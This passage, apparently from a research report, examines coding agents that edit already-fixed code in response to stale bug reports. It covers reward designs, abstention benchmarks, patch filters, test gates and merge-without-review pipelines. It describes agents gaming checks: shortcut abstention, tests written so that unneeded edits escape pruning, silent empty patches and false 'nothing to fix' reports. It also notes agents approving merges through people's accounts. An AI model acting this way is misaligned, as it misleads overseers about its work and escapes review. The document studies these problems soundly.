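A decisive test would take one model that has had no reinforcement learning on code and train copies of it that differ only in the share of training tasks where the code is already fixed and in the penalty for editing that code. The runs below use the penalty of 0.5 from the earlier calculation of when an edit raises the expected reward.

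| Already-fixed tasks | Penalty for unneeded edits | Prediction if the training mix is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never applies | Abstention on fixed code falls below the starting model's rate |
| 10% | None | Abstention falls by about as much |
| 10% | 0.5 | Abstention holds steady or rises |
| 50% | None | Abstention rises slightly at most |
| 50% | 0.5 | Abstention rises clearly, perhaps too far |

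Every run should use the same harness, prompts, number of updates and set of real bugs. Researchers would test the starting model and regular checkpoints on held-out projects, presenting each task unfixed, wrongly fixed and correctly fixed. Using the same tasks in all three states would avoid the sampling problem in FixedBench's comparison. The wrongly fixed versions matter most for interpreting a success, because a model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a recent commit, without judging whether the commit works.

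The results could also distinguish between the explanations. If the starting model edited code that was already fixed as often as the trained copies did, imitation or earlier preference training would be the better explanation. If abstention fell equally in every run, some other feature of reinforcement learning would be responsible. The traces would show whether agents had stopped noticing that the code was fixed or had noticed and edited it anyway.

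Detecting a fall from 65% to 55% with 80% power would take about 370 tasks per model if each model were tested on different tasks, and fewer if they were tested on the same ones. Repeated training runs are also necessary because two runs with identical settings can produce different models. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) trained a coding agent to stop once its work was finished. It used six training seeds and compared the resulting models with the base model, which was run four times on each task.

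Shi and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours for each run of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Five settings with three seeds each would take 2,250 GPU-hours at that rate, and coding runs would take considerably more because each attempt involves many steps in a working repository. A result from a small model might also not hold for the largest models.

A laboratory with saved checkpoints could first run FixedBench on each of them, which would take less compute. This would show whether abstention fell during reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the task mix.

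## Training rewards and software checks that could prevent unneeded edits

Adding already-fixed tasks to training does little if an empty patch and a harmless edit earn the same reward. Researchers have tried lowering the reward for larger edits and scoring a wrong answer below no answer. Teams that use someone else's model can't change its training, but they can put software checks around it. None of the studies of these remedies included stale reports, but the remedies' rules are explicit enough to work out how most of them would handle one.

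### Rewards that favour smaller edits

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, had models plant bugs in correct functions, then trained the same models to repair them. For each attempt $i$ at a repair, let $u_i$ be the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program. Let $\bar{u}$ and $s_u$ be the mean and standard deviation of $u$ among the attempts at that program that pass the tests. The penalty is

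$$P_i = \sigma\left(\frac{u_i - \bar{u}}{s_u}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the edit. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - wP_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes and at least a share } a \text{ of attempts pass} \\ 1 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes and fewer do} \\ 0 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ fails.} \end{cases}$$

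The penalty therefore applies only once the model can usually fix the bug. The main Python run for the 7-billion-parameter model used $a = 0.8$ and $w = 0.05$, so the penalty could remove at most 5% of an edit's reward.

The table gives the results for that model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in Python and in Verilog, a hardware description language. A small fix is one that passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

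| Training | Python, fixed | Python, small fix | Verilog, fixed | Verilog, small fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone led to more fixed bugs but larger edits. This before-and-after comparison, which Zhu and colleagues' experiment lacked, supports the suspicion that such training makes models edit more, at least when there is a real bug. The Verilog gains are probably overstated, because models inserted the bugs in both the training and the test programs.

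The edit-aware reward led to only slightly fewer fixes at this setting. A 3-billion-parameter model fixed 79.1% of the Python bugs with it and 80.5% with the correctness reward. A heavier penalty that applied earlier ($w = 0.2$, $a = 0.5$) lowered the larger model's Python score to 85.1%, slightly below its starting score.

Ke and colleagues worked only with single functions and removed any Python program that still passed its tests after the planted change, so they never tested repositories or code that needed no change. On an already-fixed task, their reward should at least break the tie between an empty patch and a harmless edit. Suppose one of eight attempts submits an empty patch and the other seven make equally large, harmless edits. With $w = 0.05$, the empty patch receives 0.997 and each edit receives 0.970. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in the earlier examples, turns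 that small gap into an advantage of +2.65 for the empty patch and −0.38 for each edit.

This depends on the other attempts in the group. If one of the seven edits breaks a test, its failure dominates the update, and the advantages become +0.45 for the empty patch and +0.37 for the harmless edits. If no attempt submits an empty patch, the update favours the smallest edit, even though no edit was needed. A version for repositories would also need to exclude tests and documentation from $u_i$, or it would teach agents not to write regression tests.

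### Rewards for declining

A more direct approach is to give declining its own place in the reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

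With $\lambda = 1$ the model should be more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 10$ more than 91%.

When Qwen3.5-4B was trained on competition mathematics with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), it almost never declined to answer, and it got 11.4% of problems wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, wrong answers fell to 6.25% while correct answers fell by only about one point, to 87.6%, so the penalty prevented about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. With $\lambda = 10$, only 2.75% of answers were wrong, but the model declined 34.4% of the problems and got about 63% right, losing about three correct answers for each wrong one prevented.

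Too large a penalty can stop a model from answering. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with $\lambda = 20$ ended up declining every puzzle. With $\lambda = 10$, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later, so someone who stopped the run early would have concluded that the method didn't work.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested the reward on medical questions, but not on code. Moving it to repositories unchanged would be a mistake, because a harmless edit to fixed code would count as a correct answer while declining would earn nothing. The training program has to know that the code is already fixed and score edits accordingly:

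| Reward on an already-fixed task | Empty patch | Harmless edit | Edit that breaks a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-aware | Just under 1 | Slightly less | 0 |
| Reward for declining, unchanged | 0 | 1 | $-\lambda$ |
| Reward for declining, with any edit to fixed code counted as wrong | 1 | $-\lambda$ | $-\lambda$ |

This reward can also discourage an agent from trying to fix real bugs. Suppose an agent is certain that a bug exists but has only a 30% chance of fixing it. With $\lambda = 1$, trying earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average and declining earns 0, so the agent learns to decline. That might suit a team with little time for review, but only if the agent says it couldn't fix the bug. If it says the bug is gone, someone may close a valid report. A reward for coding agents should therefore treat "I couldn't fix this" and "there is nothing to fix" as different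 answers, and penalise the second when it is false.

### Paired tasks as a training signal

AgentAbstain, the benchmark of general tool-using tasks that supplied the signal detection measures, has a design that would suit such a reward. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that means the agent should not act, such as a file whose listed version contradicts the official register. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and declines the other. A program checks whether the agent made the irreversible tool call, and a language model judges the agent's final message.

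Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones. They did worst on conflicting evidence (28%), which is probably the category closest to a stale report. Being good at a task didn't help a model recognise when to leave its flawed twin alone, and the average correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.10).

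Among failures where the problem was revealed only during the run, 74% occurred after a tool had returned the evidence. In FixedBench, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 usually gave no sign of recognising the fix. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent can read a tool's output without understanding what it implies.

Liu and colleagues conclude that restraint needs its own training objective, but they tested only finished models. For coding agents the pairs would be cheap to make. Every task in a dataset such as SWE-rebench comes with the developers' fix, so the same bug report can go with the code before the fix and the code after it. An agent that ignores the state of the code and edits with probability $q$ makes the right decision on both halves with probability

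$$q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4},$$

and one that always edits never does. If the training program scored the two halves separately, the agent that always edits would still earn up to half marks.

Scoring pairs jointly makes successes rarer. An agent that fixes 70% of real bugs and abstains on 65% of fixed code would earn a reward on only about 45% of pairs if the two outcomes were independent, and hard bugs would give it almost nothing to learn from. The agent could also learn to stop whenever it finds a recent commit about the issue, without checking whether the commit worked. Adding a third version of the code with a failed fix would prevent this shortcut, and reinforcement learning already produces many failed fixes.

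The final message matters too. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs where agents should have declined, they took no action but never said they were declining. An agent that did this with a stale report would submit an empty patch without explanation, and the report would stay open.

### Screening reports and patches with other models

Google has tested a filter that needs no retraining. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, placed one model in front of a repair agent and another behind it:

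1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the title and description of the bug, along with guidelines about what the agent can fix, and estimates whether the agent will succeed. Below a probability of 0.5, the agent never starts.
2. The agent makes up to 20 separate attempts at each remaining bug.
3. Software discards patches that fail to build or break existing tests, and runs that ended on a failed test.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and the original version of the edited files, and writes down what a correct fix should do.
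5. The same model compares the patch with that description and says whether the bug is fixed. Its confidence can serve as a stricter cut-off.

On 174 bugs that people had reported at Google, the filter raised the share of patches that passed a test neither the agent nor the filter had seen.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate of a single patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Screening of reports | 39 | 21% |
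| Screening, then a yes-or-no verdict on the patch | 33 | 29% |
| Screening, then the top quarter of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Screening, then the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

Screening the bugs and then reviewing the patches discarded many good fixes. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but only about 17 of those 47 passed the screening. Given one correct patch for a bug, the patch reviewer would have shown it to a developer 54% of the time with the yes-or-no verdict and 16% of the time with the strictest cut-off. This filtering may still be worthwhile for an agent that succeeds once in nine attempts, because reviewers' time is expensive. Newer agents fix far more bugs, so the same filter would discard more good patches.

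The filter probably wouldn't stop unneeded edits. Cambronero and colleagues assume that each bug is already known to need a code change. The screening model can't open the code, and a stale report, whose bug has already been fixed, can still meet the guidelines by being clear, specific and easy to locate. The patch reviewer judges whether the bug is fixed, and for a stale report the correct answer is yes, whatever the agent changed.

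### Removing surplus code after the edit

Goel and colleagues compared two ways of trimming a finished patch without using the benchmark's hidden tests. In pruning, software removes one block of changed code at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related model, has to justify each block and drop any it can't justify.

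| Method | Patches covered | Unneeded code found | Share of removed code that was unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 2,495 | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Removing only what both methods reject | 2,344 | 27.1% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Pruning found almost twice as much surplus code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one patch in nine. This harm outweighs the benefit for patches in which most of the code was needed, so the self-audit is safer to automate. Pruning also applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the other runs contained no test command that the software could rerun separately.

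Neither method has been tested on stale reports, since every patch in the study fixed a real bug. Pruning would fail on stale reports by design, because it never removes the last remaining block of code in a patch. Lifting that restriction would let it return an empty patch, but in a version that used only the agent's own tests, doing so lowered the share of patches that still worked from 86.6% to 84.3%. Even then, an agent could keep an unneeded edit from being pruned by writing a test that depends on it. A self-audit could reject every block, but a model that wrongly concludes the bug existed will also justify its edit.

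Jiang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, another check that would run the old and new code on the same inputs and flag any edit that never changes the output. It would miss unneeded edits that change behaviour, which include most of the surplus code in Goel and colleagues' patches and Sonnet 4.6's fixes for similar problems.

### Requiring a test that fails before the change and passes after it

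A harness could hold an agent's patch to the same rule that benchmark builders use to select tasks. Let $R_0$ be the code the agent receives, $\hat{X}$ its patch and $t$ a test of the reported behaviour. The harness accepts changes to executable code only if

$$\mathrm{exec}(t, R_0) = F \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{exec}(t, R_0 \circ \hat{X}) = P,$$

and no existing test that passed before now fails. If $t$ passes on $R_0$, the harness blocks the code change, keeps the test and reports that the bug didn't occur.

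The invented `parse_date` example shows what happens in each starting state. Its partial fix handles an empty string but not a string of spaces.

| State of the code | Input in the test | Before the patch | After a correct patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug present | Empty string | Fails | Passes | Accepts the fix |
| Partly fixed | Empty string | Passes | Passes | Blocks a needed fix |
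| Partly fixed | String of spaces | Fails | Passes | Accepts the fix |
| Already fixed | Either | Passes | Passes | Blocks an unneeded edit |

The abstain-or-fix prompt calls for much the same check, but an agent can ignore a prompt. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini sometimes edited already-fixed code even when they had the developers' tests. A harness that ran those tests first would have blocked all these edits, unless the agent supplied a different test that failed.

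Nobody appears to have measured how well such a gate works. The nearest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who looked at how agents write tests now. Among patches that included test changes, the agent had seen a test fail before the fix and pass after it in only 8.7% of cases. The figure was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. In about half of the patches, the agent wrote all its tests after the last needed code change. The gate could still accept patches from the other 91%, but the harness would have to run the late tests against the old code itself, because it can't rely on the agent's own record of the run.

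The gate blocks a real fix if its test is too narrow, as in the second row of the table, and lets an unneeded edit through if its test checks for something nobody reported. For example, an agent looking at the fully fixed `parse_date` might decide that the function should return `None` for a number instead of raising an error. It could then write a test that fails before it makes that change and passes afterward. This could happen often, because Sonnet 4.6 fixed a similar problem in most of its unneeded edits. A test can also fail on the old code only because it calls a function that the patch adds. Having another model write the test from the report alone, before the agent edits anything, would make both problems less likely. The harness should also check that the test fails in the way the user described.

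Some real bugs are hard to trigger. If a bug appears in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Others appear only with particular hardware or data. Ran and colleagues found twice as many reports they couldn't reproduce as stale ones. The gate would block an edit in both cases, so a report that can't be reproduced should go to a person instead of being closed.

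The rule also fits some requests badly. Refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so no test should fail beforehand, and a strict gate would block all refactoring. For a new feature, almost any test fails beforehand, whether or not the maintainers want the feature. Worse, some users report a bug because they have misunderstood how the software is meant to behave. A test of what they expected would fail on the current code and pass after the agent's change, so the gate would accept a patch that breaks the intended behaviour. Such reports were seven times as common as stale ones in Ran and colleagues' sample. An existing test of the intended behaviour would stop the change, but without one, the agent has to consult the documentation or ask a maintainer.

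## What happens when patches are merged without review

A reviewer who knows that a bug is gone can reject an unneeded edit, or at least ask why it is there. Many teams now let software start the agent, and several products let software approve the result. An agent can therefore change working code in response to a stale bug report without anyone reading the report or the patch.

### How events start an agent

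Cursor's *Automations* documentation lists events that can start a coding agent, including a new ticket in the issue tracker Linear, a new error in the monitoring service Sentry, a PagerDuty alert to on-call engineers, and a message in a Slack channel. The agent can open a pull request unless the user turns that option off. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a similar feature that can start the Copilot agent whenever someone creates an issue.

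Anthropic's Claude Code routines are saved jobs that run without permission prompts. In one suggested use, a monitoring alert starts a routine that compares the error with recent commits and drafts a fix for the on-call engineer to review.

*Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma) describes how Cursor handles its own bug reports. When a report arrives in Slack, an agent checks for duplicates, creates a ticket, looks for the cause, attempts a fix and replies with a summary. The duplicate check might catch some stale reports, but the description doesn't mention checking whether the bug still occurs. Cursor's documentation does advise users to specify when the agent should "do nothing", and this kind of permission made agents abstain more often in FixedBench.

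### How a patch can reach the code unread

On GitHub, each project decides which approvals and automated checks a pull request needs. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that merges the change as soon as it meets those requirements. If the project requires no review, passing the checks is enough. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes the same option for Claude, along with a setting that lets Claude try to fix failing checks by itself.

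If a project does require an approval, software can now provide it. Copilot's approval can count towards the required number if an administrator turns this on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* says that an agent can approve changes it classes as low-risk. Two companies that sell automated code review, cubic and Greptile, offer similar features, though cubic's is off by default and Greptile's is in beta.

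These filters would probably let many unneeded edits through. The companies' descriptions focus on risk and defects, and a redundant check in a single file is low-risk and may contain no defect. A team could add a rule that changes must be necessary, but the approving agent would then have to find out whether the bug still existed before the edit.

Default settings often keep a person involved. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that Copilot's pull requests begin as drafts that need human approval, and that the developer who requested one can't approve it. In a forum post, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a Cursor user complained that the approval agent couldn't approve changes made by the user's other Cursor agents, and considered giving the approval agent a separate identity to get around this. A team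 can build a pipeline without human review, but usually has to do so deliberately.

### How often nobody reads the patch

Nobody appears to have counted how many patches go from a new ticket to a merge without a human reading them. The available studies measure recorded reviews, mostly in open-source projects.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review on 71% of agents' pull requests, but only other agents had reviewed 58% of those. Multiplying the shares suggests that about 30% had any recorded human review. The share that a person read is higher, because a maintainer can inspect a patch without commenting. Many of these pull requests may never have been merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only agents had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only humans had reviewed.

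*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found that 288 of 364 merged patches (79%) had no exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. Someone may still have read these patches before merging them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. A human other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between them and other developers.

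Records can also overstate human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, found that agents had issued approval and merge commands through people's accounts. The records show that an agent issued each command, but not whether a person had told it to.

Merging patches without anyone reading them therefore seems fairly common, at least in open source. Full automation from ticket to merge is probably much rarer.

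### A week of 1,000 reports

Suppose a company receives 1,000 bug reports a week and lets Sonnet 4.6 handle them without review. Of these, 200 are stale, 50 concern bugs with a wrong or incomplete fix, and the other 750 describe real bugs that nobody has tried to fix. The rates that Gloaguen and colleagues measured give the following weekly totals.

| Outcome | Plain-issue prompt | Abstain-or-fix prompt |
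|---|---|---|
| Unneeded edits, from 200 stale reports | 70 | 39 |
| Broken code left untouched, from 50 partly fixed bugs | 35 | 41 |
| Partly fixed bugs resolved, out of 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Other bugs resolved, out of 750 | 540 | 544 |

With the plain-issue prompt, roughly one merged patch in ten would be an unneeded edit. Each week, the abstain-or-fix prompt prevents 31 of these edits and leaves about 5 more broken cases untouched, which results in only about one fewer actual fix.

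Both prompts leave more than 200 of the 750 ordinary bugs unresolved, which is a bigger problem than either error. Some of those failures would be wrong patches, and without review they would be merged. Newer models fix more bugs, so this number has probably fallen.

The assumption of 200 stale reports is also high, about twice the share that real bug trackers suggest even for old reports. If $S$ is the number of stale reports and $P$ the number of partly fixed bugs, the abstain-or-fix prompt prevents $0.155S$ unneeded edits and adds $0.106P$ wrongful abstentions. The two are equal when

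$$S = \frac{0.106}{0.155}P \approx 0.68P,$$

or about 34 stale reports if there are 50 partly fixed bugs.

| Stale reports per 1,000 | Unneeded edits, plain issue | Unneeded edits, abstain or fix | Edits prevented | Extra wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 70.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 140.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 | 5.3 |

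The choice also depends on how harmful each error is. With 200 stale reports, the plain-issue prompt is better only if a wrongful abstention is more than about six times as harmful as an unneeded edit. With 100, the threshold is about three times.

FixedBench tested only 150 wrongly fixed cases, so the true figure for the extra 5.3 could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 through chance alone. Those cases were also unusually hard, so a company whose failed fixes were more obvious would see fewer wrongful abstentions under either prompt.

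### Whether damage accumulates

Each unreviewed patch becomes part of the code that the next agent receives. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* tested how this affects later tasks using SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The study covered five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

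Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. If the tests from all earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

The loss came mainly from test failures left by the agent's earlier work. In 68% of cases, the code the agent started from already failed tests from previous tasks, and agents almost never fixed it. When that code passed those tests, agents did about as well as on the developers' code.

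This is mildly reassuring about unneeded edits that break nothing. The researchers also found no link between the number of extra lines in an agent's earlier change and failure on the next task. But that analysis included only 36 cases in which the agent failed on its own code but succeeded on the developers' code, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Two earlier changes are also far fewer than the thousands an automated pipeline could make in a year.

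In one of the paper's examples, an agent caused harm by changing too little. It had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. It changed only the lines that the task used, while the developers had defined the missing names for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the developers' definitions, so the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. An agent that aims only to make small edits could cause more problems of this kind.

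BOBA-Bench, a benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta, contains 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Within a chain, each request starts from the code as the agent left it after the previous one. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests given individually but only 51% of whole chains.

That comparison exaggerates the decline, because a chain counts as complete only if everything works at the end. An agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each request would get all 20 right only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), so the drop from 95% to 51% doesn't show that one mistake makes the next more likely.

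In a matched comparison, the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they followed an undetected mistake than when they started from the developers' code. When the earlier work had passed its tests, building on an agent's code instead of a human's raised the failure rate by only about 1 percentage point on average. Agents also can't be relied on to find such mistakes in review, since they judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

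Neither study isolates unneeded edits, because both consist of tasks that called for a change. For all but one of the models in BOBA-Bench, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. Some of that damage may have come from unneeded edits, but a necessary edit can have the same side effect. In ten SWE-Maintain cases, an agent's earlier changes had already solved the next task. The researchers excluded these cases from their final comparison, although these cases would have been a natural test of whether agents leave finished code alone.

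### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against rapid deterioration comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, while the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

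By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share with a human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review had risen from about 19% to 84%. About 21% had a review with a written comment, down from 39%. Many of the remaining reviews may have been cursory.

Even so, people had approved or commented on two thirds of the changes, and the company introduced automatic approval only late in the study. Most of the work also came from developers using AI tools. They could decide that a ticket was out of date before asking for a patch, whereas nobody makes that check when an agent starts automatically from a new ticket.

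Reverts are also a poor measure of unneeded edits. Someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and few people would notice a redundant check that breaks nothing. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

The researchers also looked for bug fixes soon after AI-authored changes. Developers were no more likely to follow these changes with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. But bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. The study is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but it provides little evidence about whether unneeded edits were accumulating.

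### Which costs researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have timed the review of unneeded edits, but studies have measured extra review time for AI-written code in general. At the same company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. They didn't need more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds. Merging without review saves this time at first, but someone who later works on the code may still have to figure out why the edit is there.

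The claim that the extra code itself does harm still rests mostly on argument. AI Council's *How Action Bias Breaks Autonomous Software Maintenance*, a summary of a talk on FixedBench, warns that unneeded edits compound into technical debt. No study has measured how much harder these edits make later work, and the SWE-Maintain results suggest that agents cope well with extra code that passes its tests.

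Some evidence on regressions (changes that break something that used to work) comes from Cuadron and Gupta, who told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that randomly chosen correct submissions had failed verification. The work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. If stale reports had the same effect, 200 of them a week would break something about four times. This is a rough estimate, because the agents were returning to their own recent work and the tests wouldn't catch every fault. The risk is much higher when an agent rewrites many files, as Codex did when it followed outdated instructions.

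Closing tickets for bugs that remain may be the most serious harm, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Suppose the company in the example closes every report for which the agent submits an empty patch. Under the abstain-or-fix prompt, it would correctly close 161 stale reports and wrongly close 41 reports of partly fixed bugs, so about one closure in five would be a mistake. With only 25 stale reports a week, two in three closures would be mistakes. Wrongful abstentions on the other 750 bugs would raise both error rates.

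For comparison, human developers who closed reports as not reproducible were known to be wrong about 2% of the time, which is probably an underestimate. A company that merges patches automatically could still have a person confirm each closure. In the example, that would mean checking a little over 200 reports a week instead of reading about 600 or more patches.
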